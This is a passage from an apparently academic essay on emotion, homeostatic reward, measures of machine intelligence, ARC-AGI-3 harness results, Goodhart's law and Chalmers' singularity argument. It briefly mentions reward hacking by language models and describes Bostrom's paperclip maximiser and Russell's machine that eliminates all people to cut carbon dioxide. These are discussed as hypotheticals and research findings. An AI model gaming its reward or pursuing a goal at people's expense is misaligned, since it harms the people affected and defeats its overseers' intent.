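The right setting depends on the task. An agent with a learning rate of 0.1 averages over roughly its last ten results, which suits a stable world. At 0.5 it averages over about two, so it adapts quickly to change but also reacts to chance. If two options have estimated values of 1 and 2, an agent using one common rule picks the better option 73% of the time at a moderate level of randomness and over 99% at a low one. An agent about 20 steps from its goal needs a discount factor of around 0.95, because with a much lower one the goal hardly affects its choices.

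Doya suggested that emotion is the system that makes these adjustments. Neuroscientists had mostly studied emotion as an emergency programme for escaping or freezing, much as Simon had described it as an interrupt. On Doya's account, emotion also changes how an animal learns after the emergency.

Later experiments supported parts of the proposal but not its one-to-one pairing of chemicals with settings. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from a course at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes studies in which serotonin neurons fired more while rats waited for food or water, and in which activating these neurons made animals more willing to wait. These results fit a role for serotonin in setting the time horizon, but other experiments linked the same neurons to switching between choices and to the learning rate. Noradrenaline seems to have opposite effects depending on its timing,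 since short bursts may help an animal pick the best response while steady activity encourages it to explore.

For machines, it matters more that something adjusts the settings than which chemical does it. In 2003 Schweighofer and Doya tested reinforcement learning as a way for a program to tune its own settings. In 2018 Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on many versions of a choice task with different reward probabilities. The network could then adapt to new probabilities without changing its connections further. Both results suggest that software can perform at least some of the functions that Doya assigned to emotion.

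### Mood as a sign that things are improving

Moods outlast the events that cause them and affect how people judge unrelated things. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) argued that this spillover can be useful, and proposed that mood is a running estimate of whether rewards are getting better or worse overall.

Suppose a monkey expects ten fruits from each tree in a wood, but rain has raised the yield everywhere to 14. The monkey moves each estimate halfway towards what it finds, so after the first tree it raises its estimate for that tree to 12. A learner without moods would do the same at the second tree, without applying what it found at the first. But if the pleasant surprise has improved the monkey's mood, the next 14 fruits might seem as good as 16. It then raises its estimate for the second tree to 13, which is closer to the truth. The same bias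 helps when rewards keep rising, as they do in spring, because expectations would otherwise lag behind.

The bias causes trouble if it lasts too long. If 14 fruits keep seeming like 16, the monkey comes to expect 16 and is disappointed once its mood returns to normal. The disappointment lowers its mood, which makes the next tree seem worse than it is. Eldar and colleagues suggested that such a cycle might contribute to the mood swings of bipolar disorder.

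Some of their evidence came from gambling games in which people reported how happy they were. Happiness depended on whether players were doing better than expected rather than on how much they had won, and a smartphone version with 18,420 participants gave the same result. In another experiment, people won or lost seven dollars on a wheel of fortune between playing two sets of slot machines with similar odds. Among those who described themselves as emotionally unstable, the winners later preferred the machines they had played after the win, and the losers preferred those from before the loss.

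These findings show that surprises affect mood and that mood can bias learning, but not that the bias helps people learn. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* found that happiness in its task depended on errors that were useful for learning, not on reward, which complicates the first finding. The best evidence that something like mood helps learning comes from artificial agents. *The pursuit of happiness* found that agents learnt faster in many environments when their reward also depended on prior expectations and comparisons, though this could make their evaluations unstable. A designer could therefore give a machine something like mood, but would have to control these side effects.

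### Gros on choosing among goals

In *Emotional control*, the physicist Claudius Gros (2011) made the stronger claim that an advanced AI would need emotion. He distinguished specialised programs whose task people choose, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, from a universal intelligence that must keep its own body working and decide for itself what to do. Such an intelligence has to divide its time between many activities, and Gros called choosing among them the motivational problem.

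In theory, the agent could have one overall measure of success and calculate which action raises it most. Gros doubted that any agent could do this in real time. Even a vastly superhuman one would know only a tiny part of the present and future state of the world, and it would always have too little time and computing power for the calculation. It would need a quick way to choose its current goal, and he argued that emotion provides this in people. A father playing chess against a colleague tries to win, but against his young daughter he may try to lose without her noticing. His skill is the same in both games, but his feelings towards his opponent determine his goal.

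Gros also suggested that emotional control differs from other kinds of regulation because an emotion has a preferred level. An angry person, for example, looks for actions that will make her less angry and finds them rewarding. He left aside whether the agent feels anything. Since animals with more varied behaviour seem to have more emotions, he speculated that superhuman machines would be "hyper-emotional".

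Gros's argument about scarce resources is sound, and it applies to machines of any size. It shows that a self-directed agent needs some approximate method for choosing goals, as the frame problem had shown for choosing facts, but it does not show that the method must resemble emotion. Gros pointed out that existing advanced intelligences all use emotional control, but these are animals with related brains, so they may share it because of common ancestry. If any process that switches goals and has preferred levels counts as emotion, his claim becomes more plausible and easier for an engineer to satisfy. The claim does not set a limit on machine intelligence under either reading, since Gros expected machines to have the emotions they needed. He also thought that specialised programs without such emotions might always be the better investment.

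### Reward as the relief of a need

Reinforcement learning explains how an agent can pursue reward but not why anything is rewarding in the first place. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived reward from homeostasis. They described the body as a list of quantities, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a set point at which it ought to be. The drive is a measure of how far the body is from its set points, and reward is the fall in drive:

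reward = drive before − drive after

In a simple case, the agent has one need, and the drive is the square of its deficit. If a meal supplies two units of food, its reward depends on how hungry the agent is:

| Deficit before | Deficit after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | −2 (too full) | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same formula makes the agent cautious. At a deficit of 5, a guaranteed meal of two units gives a reward of 16. An even chance of four units or nothing supplies the same amount of food on average, but the reward is either 24 or 0, an average of 12. Keramati and Gutkin used this to explain why animals often avoid risk.

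With several needs, their general formula adds up the deficits, each raised to a power n, and takes the m-th root of the total. If n is 4 and m is 2, an agent with only one need has the same drive as in the table. If it is also thirsty, with a water deficit of 5, the reward for the same meal falls from 16 to about 8.8. This matches experiments in which one strong need weakens an animal's interest in satisfying another.

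Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent maximising this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided it discounts the future. Writing D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step, the total discounted reward on a route that ends at the set point is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, so it can increase its reward only by reducing the sum in the last bracket, the discounted total of its future drives. If γ is 1, that term disappears and the route doesn't affect the total reward. For example, an agent with a deficit of 5 might reduce it to 3 and then to 0, or let it grow to 8 before eating enough to reach 0. Without discounting, both routes give a total reward of 25. With γ at 0.9, the safer route gives 24.1 and the more dangerous one 18.6.

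Because the agent learns to predict, it can also act before a need arises. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature, but in one experiment where a signal came before each injection, the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learnt to warm itself in the same way, because this reduced the total deviation.

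However, a bodily need does not guarantee sensible behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin assumed that animals judge food's effect on the body by its taste, before they have digested it. They modelled very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus to its reward. In the example above, a bonus of 4 for each meal has the same effect as raising the set point by one unit, so the agent keeps eating after it has had enough. They also acknowledged that their theory does not cover rewards without a known set point, such as company or novelty.

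### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) objected that AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They proposed building robots from soft materials and giving them the overriding goal of keeping their own bodies in working order. They expected such machines to have an equivalent of feeling, to work better across a range of environments, and to be useful for studying consciousness.

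Machines that regulate themselves are not new. *Mortal Computation* (2023) describes the homeostat, an electrical device by the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby that kept a quantity within a set range. If someone cut one of its wires, it could switch to other circuits until it found one that worked. Man and Damasio's proposal also requires vulnerability, which *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) defines as a circular relation in which a body's condition affects the agent's ability to look after that body, as when a hungry animal becomes too weak to find food.

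Man, Damasio and Neven tested a version of this idea in software in *Need is All You Need* (2022). Their program learnt to recognise handwritten digits. Periodically, for example after 100 images, it could "ingest" the current digit. Ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 would raise the program's learning rate slightly, and ingesting one from 0 to 4 would lower it. The program tried both the current and the new rate on recent images and ingested the digit only if the new rate gave better results.

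To simulate an unstable world, the researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that a 0 was labeled "nine" and a 9 "zero". With no swaps, a program with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the constant-rate program's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating program kept improving.

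This is evidence that adjusting the learning rate helps in a changing world, as Doya's account implies. It is weaker evidence that vulnerability helps. Man and colleagues argued that a program that can be harmed by its own mistakes has a reason to be accurate. But in the algorithm they print, the rate changes according to the digit the program identifies, even if it is wrong, so a misreading does no direct harm. A program could also run the same test of two rates without waiting for a suitable digit. The researchers also did not compare their method with Adam, a standard technique for adjusting the size of each learning step.

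A machine that protects itself could endanger others, and Man and colleagues suggested that empathy might reduce the risk. Yoshida and Man tested this with two simulated agents, only one of which could reach food. At each step, that agent could eat or pass food to its partner. It rarely shared when its reward depended only on its own energy, and showing it the partner's energy level made little difference. It shared regularly only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own. The result held in two other environments where the agents could move around.

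Other work extends the method but does not settle whether vulnerability helps. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe simulated agents that learnt to move their whole bodies because they had to reach food. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies homeostatic reward to eating over long periods. The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) combines Keramati and Gutkin's idea with one like Doya's. It proposes that estimates of an agent's internal state should both supply its reward and adjust how it learns. The digit and food-sharing experiments ran entirely in software, so they do not test what Man and Damasio expected of soft materials. They also measured only behaviour, so they do not test the claim about feeling.

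### Whether a need prevents optimisation

In the worked example, the same meal is worth 16, 4 or −4, depending on how hungry the agent is. The agent's behaviour can still be optimised if its hunger counts as part of its state. "At the table with a deficit of 5" and "at the table with a deficit of 0" are then two states, and eating has a fixed reward in each. An agent that recorded only where it was and what it ate could not be optimised in this way, because it would find no stable value for a meal.

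Yoshida and colleagues describe the problem with one set of states for the body and another for the surroundings, linked by the resources that the agent can consume. If the designer knows how both behave, finding the best course of action is a standard problem in control theory; otherwise, the agent can learn from experience. The best course of action may make one need worse for a while, as when a fever helps the body fight an infection.

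Adding needs does make learning harder. An agent that can be in 100 places has 100 states to learn about. If it also has ten levels of hunger and ten of thirst, it has 10,000, although a neural network can reduce the work by treating similar states alike. The agent must also decide when to stop drinking at a known spring and look for food. These are difficulties of the kind in claim (c), that intelligence is possible but takes longer or requires more resources to reach, and the machine with needs faces them rather than the one without.

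Homeostasis puts a ceiling on the score, because the drive cannot fall below zero. An agent already at its set points gains nothing by eating more. This limits the agent's goals, but its abilities can still improve. In an unpredictable world, it could always get better at foreseeing droughts or storing food, and so stay closer to its set points for longer.

### Whose set point it is

Defenders of embodiment can accept the mathematics and still object that the need is not really the agent's. Man and colleagues made this criticism of earlier work, in which designers told a program to keep an arbitrary number within a range and called the number "homeostatic". If a programmer changes the temperature set point from 37 to 50, the simulated agent will pursue 50 just as readily and nothing in it will break, whereas a person whose body temperature rises above 45°C will die. On this view, the program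 follows an instruction about a number and lacks the stake that a person has in her temperature.

Animals did not choose their set points either. Keramati and Gutkin treat them as products of evolution, so a need can belong to an agent that did not choose it. A better test is whether missing the set point damages the agent's ability to keep functioning. By that test, a robot that must reach a charger before its battery runs out has a need, even though engineers designed the battery. The digit-reading program has at most a weak need, because a bad learning rate makes it less accurate but does not stop it from running.

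The objection is therefore stronger as a claim about whether anything matters to the machine than as a claim about performance, since an agent can be very effective at pursuing a goal its designer chose. Performance does suffer if the designer sets the wrong limit. Suppose engineers tell a robot to keep its motors below 60°C, but in a dusty factory they wear out at 50°C. A robot that only checks its temperature will ruin its motors. One that detects that it is slowing down, and learns from this, could discover the lower limit. Researchers could measure how much this helps by comparing two robots with identical bodies, only one of which can revise its set points after damage. If that robot lasted longer, Man and Damasio would have better evidence that vulnerability is useful, though engineers might get the same benefit by adding a wear sensor.

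## From 2007: measures of machine intelligence and their dependence on the setting

A trial of two robots in a dusty factory would show which one lasts longer there, but the ranking might be different in a cleaner place. The same doubt applies to intelligence in general. If every way of acting is good only in particular settings, "optimal performance" is meaningless unless the setting is specified, and the definition of superintelligence may need to specify one too.

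### Three boxes

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never look in the same place twice do equally well when averaged over every possible problem of a given size, with each problem counted equally. They called this the no-free-lunch theorem.

Suppose someone wants to find a full box among three, A, B and C, in as few looks as possible. Each box may be full or empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. If she opens the boxes in the order A, B, C, she succeeds on the first look in four arrangements, on the second in two and on the third in one. In the eighth, every box is empty and she looks three times without finding a full one. Her average is (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 3) ÷ 8 = 1.75 looks, and every other order gives the same result. She can't improve on it by reacting to what she finds, because across all eight arrangements she learns nothing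 about the other boxes by opening one.

If she knows that A is full, the order matters. Starting with A takes one look. Starting with B takes one look if B is full and two if it is empty, because she then turns to A, so the average is 1.5. The advantage disappears once the arrangements in which A is empty count as well:

| Order | Average looks if A is full | Average looks if A is empty | Average over all eight |
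|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| B, A, C | 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 |

This doesn't set an upper limit on intelligence, because nearly all the arrangements in such an average have no pattern. A row of 100 boxes, each full or empty, has about 10³⁰ possible arrangements. Only 101 of them have all the full boxes before all the empty ones. A searcher who knows the row has this pattern can work out the contents of every box by opening at most seven, halving the uncertain stretch each time. Without any pattern, she would have to open all 100.

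The world has many regularities of this kind. Objects mostly stay where they are, and berries that look alike tend to taste alike. A machine that used such regularities better than people do would outperform them in this world, and its poor results in patternless worlds would not matter. The theorem also applies to people. Averaged over all possible worlds, an experienced doctor does no better than someone who guesses, yet doctors are useful in this one. The theorem does show that a method gets its advantage from fitting its setting. The searcher needs some knowledge about the boxes, but the theorem does not require it to come from a particular source, whether her senses, evolution or a note on the lid.

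### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

If no method is best when all worlds count equally, one can count some worlds more than others. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did so in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and proposed this measure:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing actions in the light of what has happened so far.
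- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum Σ covers every environment that a computer program could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An agent that earns 0.8 in an environment of 3 bits adds 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1 to its score, while a perfect result in an environment of 10 bits adds less than 0.001. The measure is defined without reference to bodies, feelings or human beings. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith later objected to defining intelligence through reward at all.

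Hutter had already described AIXI, a theoretical agent meant to get the highest possible score. Before each action it considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, since there are infinitely many programs to consider. The measure also cannot be computed exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for an environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes the measure hard to turn into a practical test. They ran agents on a sample of randomly generated programs instead.

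Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. It deals with decisions made with missing data, where the simplest hypothesis can fit every record and still be wrong. Suppose a clinic treats 100 people and only 50 come back, of whom 40 are well. The simplest assumption, that the others did equally well, gives a recovery rate of 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. No analyst, however clever, can narrow that range without finding the missing patients or learning why they stayed away.

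### Which language describes the world

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's measure needs a reference machine, which is what theorists call the device that runs the programs.

An agent might be tested in two worlds, one that gives a reward of 1 for pressing a left key and one that gives it for pressing a right key. In one programming language, the left-key world takes 2 bits to describe and the right-key world takes 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. In a second language, the lengths are reversed. An agent that always presses left scores 0.25 under the first language and about 0.03 under the second, and an agent that always presses right gets the reverse. The two languages therefore rank these agents in opposite orders. But an agent that tries both keys and then keeps pressing the rewarded one might earn 0.9 in each world. It would then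 score about 0.253 under either language, more than both of the others.

Learning makes up for a bad choice of language here because a mistake does little harm. If one press of the wrong key ended the game for good, the agent could not safely try both keys. It would have to assume it was in whichever world was simpler to describe in its language.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can score close to the lowest possible value when the measure uses a different reference machine from AIXI's own. They constructed a reference machine that gives a very short program to a world in which any departure from a fixed routine permanently ends all reward. An AIXI that uses this machine sticks to the routine as long as it yields a little reward, so it never finds out that the danger is imaginary. AIXI is guaranteed the highest score only if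 the measure and the agent use the same machine.

Contrived machines like this one are easy to reject, but theorists have no agreed rule for choosing among the more reasonable ones. How Legg and Hutter's measure ranks agents therefore depends on which worlds one chooses to treat as simple, much as the searcher's best order depended on what she knew about box A.

### Bennett's argument against software minds

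In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) sees Leike and Hutter's result as a symptom of a wider mistake. A program's performance depends on the program itself (f₁), on whatever interprets it (f₂), and on the world in which it pursues its goals (f₃). He writes this as f₃(f₂(f₁)). If an engineer crosses two wires in a robot, the program that used to steer it around a chair will steer it into the chair. Bennett concludes that a claim about the performance of f₁ alone is subjective. He calls making such claims computational dualism, after Descartes's view that the mind is a separate substance that acts on the body through the pineal gland. He thinks theories of software superintelligence share this flaw.

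Bennett proposes to describe a mind as part of its environment. In his formal model, a system has a vocabulary, the set of facts about the world that it can express. A task pairs inputs with correct outputs, and a policy is a constraint on which outputs the system may give. Several policies usually fit the examples seen so far. Bennett selects the weakest, the one that rules out the least, whereas Hutter would select the one with the shortest description. A forager who has safely eaten three red berries near a stream could adopt "eat red berries" or "eat red berries that grow near a stream". The first policy is weaker because it allows more.

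Bennett argues that the weakest correct policy is the most likely to work in new cases. His upper bound on intelligence combines that policy with the vocabulary that leaves the most room for weak policies. Real systems have limited vocabularies, so they must fall short of this bound. He infers that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities, will be "safer, but more limited, than has been theorised".

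His premise is sound, since a program does nothing unless something runs it. But the claim can easily be made about the whole system instead. Kasparov lost to a program running on particular hardware under the rules of chess, and nobody needed to know how good the program was on its own. Superintelligence is usually defined by a system's performance, so a program, a computer and sensors could together meet the definition.

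Bennett also acknowledges that the choice of reference machine matters little for a system that only predicts a sequence and never acts on it, because changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. The dependence becomes a serious problem when the system acts and cannot undo its mistakes. People face the same problem, since someone who believes that every mushroom is deadly will never discover otherwise.

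The upper bound assumes that all tasks are equally likely, an assumption similar to the equal counting in the no-free-lunch theorem. Bennett defends it by arguing that any other assumption would mean the environment preferred some goals. But some tasks can be more common without anyone preferring them, as when a hospital treats more pneumonia than snakebite. When some tasks are more common than others, the weakest policy may not be the best choice.

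Even if the assumption holds, the bound does not give a level of intelligence that machines cannot pass. It applies to people too, and Bennett does not estimate how far below it they are. "More limited than theorised" is a comparison with agents such as AIXI, which would need infinite computing power. A machine could fall far short of AIXI and still surpass every human being. His argument therefore does not establish claim (b), that machine intelligence stops at some level below superintelligence. His case about particular tasks is stronger. He suggests that more intelligence would not make most people better drivers, and that no amount of it would help in finding meaning in random noise.

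### Chollet and the cost of learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, took a different approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to judging intelligence by skill, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or by building the answers in. Bennett makes a similar point about a lookup table, which can predict perfectly if it already contains every case. Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its finer weights, his formula is roughly

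intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after five million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

Chollet thought that a useful measure has to name the range of tasks it covers, and he did not claim that his own was independent of the setting. He chose tasks that people can learn starting from knowledge nearly everyone has, such as what an object is and how to count. Each of his puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that two people who took the private set scored 97% and 98%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs these tests, reports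 leading scores only on hidden puzzles, so that nobody can train a model on the answers.

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring at launch. For each level, the score is

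(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that needs 20 actions where the reference player needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The reference player was the second best of ten people who had never seen the game. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the model can think for as long as it likes before each one. The score therefore measures economy of experience and leaves out economy of computing.

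### One model, two harnesses

The best models scored below 1% at the launch. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and also, on the same day, 99.9%. The difference lay mainly in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model, returns its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

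| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the adapter with the reasoning setting at "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. When both used maximum effort, the adapter run cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

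OpenAI had already explained the likely cause in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders. When an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played in the official harness of the time, the harness discarded its private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra also support this explanation.

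Headlines made the gap between models look larger than it was. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage did the same. But the headline of that correction overstates the harness's role. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so Astra still had to discover the rules.

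Other harnesses do contain such knowledge. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one that scored 95.3% on the public games, into which the foundation put as much human understanding of the games as it could. In a test with Duke University, a hand-made harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew but left it at 0% on one they didn't. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5, whose official score was about 30%, but the higher figure comes from the harness's own developers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out harnesses made for the benchmark.

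The dispute about Otto's notebook also applies to Astra's two scores. On the extended view, the preserved reasoning is part of the player, so the Standard harness removes part of its mind between moves. On the embedded view, the player is the model alone, and the adapter is a good tool. The scores are the same on either view, so a buyer needs to know which harness produced them more than which view is right. The Standard harness has the advantage of treating all companies alike when they are compared with each other, but the adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people, since the human players kept their memories from one move to the next.

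Astra, run in the adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in their use of actions. The result is strong evidence that a system without a living body can explore an unfamiliar setting efficiently, at least when the setting is a small game with fixed rules. ARC Prize does not regard it as proof of AGI, because the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

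The same effect has since appeared with physical machines. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra directed robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With new controls that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without a new model response for each one, it succeeded in all ten attempts and took a median of four minutes. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but the gain in speed is large, and it came without any change to the model.

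### Goodhart's law

Once developers have a measure, they try to raise their systems' scores on it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone relies on it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

One reason is that selecting for high scores also selects for luck, and stricter selection selects for more of it. Suppose a company trains and tests many versions of a model, and each score is the sum of skill and luck, which are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. A version that scores 20 points above average will typically be only 10 points above average in skill.

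Another reason is that a system under pressure to score well finds ways to do so that its designers did not intend. For example, a program that predicts transfers to intensive care could score very well by waiting until the records show that a doctor has requested an intensive care bed. Its predictions would be correct but useless as warnings. Reward hacking is the extreme case. In later experiments, steering language models changed how often it occurred.

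ARC-AGI-3 may provide a milder example. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, up from the previous official record of 7.8%, and ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did, and the two tests may measure different abilities.

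Keeping a test's puzzles hidden prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the test still measures only the kinds of task it includes. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, and so miss much of what makes real work messy. A developer who optimises for such tasks may make little progress on the others, which the score doesn't measure.

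This limits what anyone can gain by optimising one measure, but not how capable a machine can become. Developers can replace a measure that has stopped working, as ARC Prize has done twice, though they may notice the problem late. Having a body with needs would not protect a machine from Goodhart's law either. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the body measures food by its taste, and a food company that optimises for taste can sell people meals that leave them worse fed.

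## From 2010: the argument is turned on superintelligence

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that machines would quickly come to far surpass people in intelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's idea into an argument with separate premises, so that opponents would have to choose which one to deny. Several opponents replied that his and others' accounts of superintelligence leave out emotion, the body or the setting.

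### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He argues:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
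4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. He also assumes that nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities, as a nuclear war or a ban on research might.

Chalmers gives two reasons for expecting AI. The brain is a machine whose parts obey natural laws, so engineers should eventually be able to copy its behaviour closely. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He expects AI+ to follow because engineers can usually improve a method that works. A learning program, for example, can be given a better algorithm or more training. Having children is an exception, because it produces human-level intelligence but offers no obvious way to exceed that level.

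The step to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, machines become over 100 times as intelligent after 49 generations. But if each gain is only half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total gain never reaches 22%. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He doubts that they would prevent an intelligence explosion, because small differences between designers can have large effects. He compares the difference between Alan Turing and an average person to the difference between having a computer and having nothing of importance. Turing also had colleagues and a long mathematical tradition to draw on, and critics of the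 argument stress this kind of support.

Chalmers judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so a machine could count as superintelligent without feeling or understanding anything. He also gives a version of the argument that needs no overall measure of intelligence. It requires only that people can build a machine that programs better than they do, that each such machine can build one that programs better still, and that other abilities improve along with programming. He admits that the last condition might fail, so that a machine could become a superb programmer and still be bad at making peace.

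### Intelligence and goals

Chalmers's argument is about how capable machines could become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what goals a highly capable machine would have. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up all the Earth's resources as it invents ingenious ways to make them.

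Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, agrees with Bostrom. He imagines a machine told to return carbon dioxide in the air to its preindustrial level, whose solution is to eliminate all people. In both men's arguments, the machine can cause harm without hating anyone, because its goal leaves out most of what people care about.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, and does not imply that anyone is likely to build a paperclip machine. To refute it, a critic has to show that high intelligence cannot exist without certain goals or values. A critic of Chalmers would only have to show that machines will stop improving somewhere below superintelligence.

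### A network of people and machines

Francis Heylighen, a researcher in cybernetics, answered Chalmers in 2012 in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*. He argued that intelligence depends on a rich, continuous exchange with the world through sensing and acting. A program shut inside a computer has no such exchange, so it could not keep making itself more intelligent by redesigning its own code. Heylighen did expect superhuman intelligence, but only in a network of people, computers and other technologies that he called the global brain. He therefore applied claim (a), that machine intelligence is impossible without the missing ingredient, only to isolated machines.

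Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that if a body and a culture are crucial, engineers can build them in. They could put the AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its surroundings. He accepted that the simulation would take more computing power, and in a rough estimate allowed an extra century for it. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values could slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers answered that Heylighen's only reason was that values need a rich environment, and that an embodied AI would have one.

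This reply turns Heylighen's claim (a) into claim (c), that intelligence is possible but takes more time or resources to reach. It is effective against the idea that a machine cannot have a body or a setting, but less convincing about how easy these would be to build, because "culture" includes schools, laboratories and several thousand years of written argument.

The two views are closer than they appear, because Chalmers counts a person whose mind extends into technology as artificial. By his definition, a sufficiently intelligent network of people and computers could qualify as AI+. The views differ over whether people would remain an essential part of it. Chalmers suspects they would not, because biological brains are slow and their structure limits what anyone can add to them.

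### One scale or many

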